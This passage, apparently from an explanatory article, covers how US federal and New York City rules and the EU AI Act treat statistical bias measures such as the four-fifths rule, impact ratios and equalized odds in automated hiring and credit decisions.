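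The Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, are also losing official support. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from federal hiring regulations, effective July 31. The law firm NT Lakis notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. In its regulatory agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive portions, effective January 2027. The EEOC said this would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

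Neither the executive order nor the opinion names demographic parity or equalized odds. Some local rules still use selection rates. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit with "impact ratios", which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. With the bank's figures of 30% and 60%, the lower group's ratio would be 0.5. The city sets no minimum ratio, and the calculation does not include job performance.

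The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring and recruitment, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law. The Act does not define these biases statistically or mention equalized odds or demographic parity. Existing equality law will determine which differences providers have to justify.
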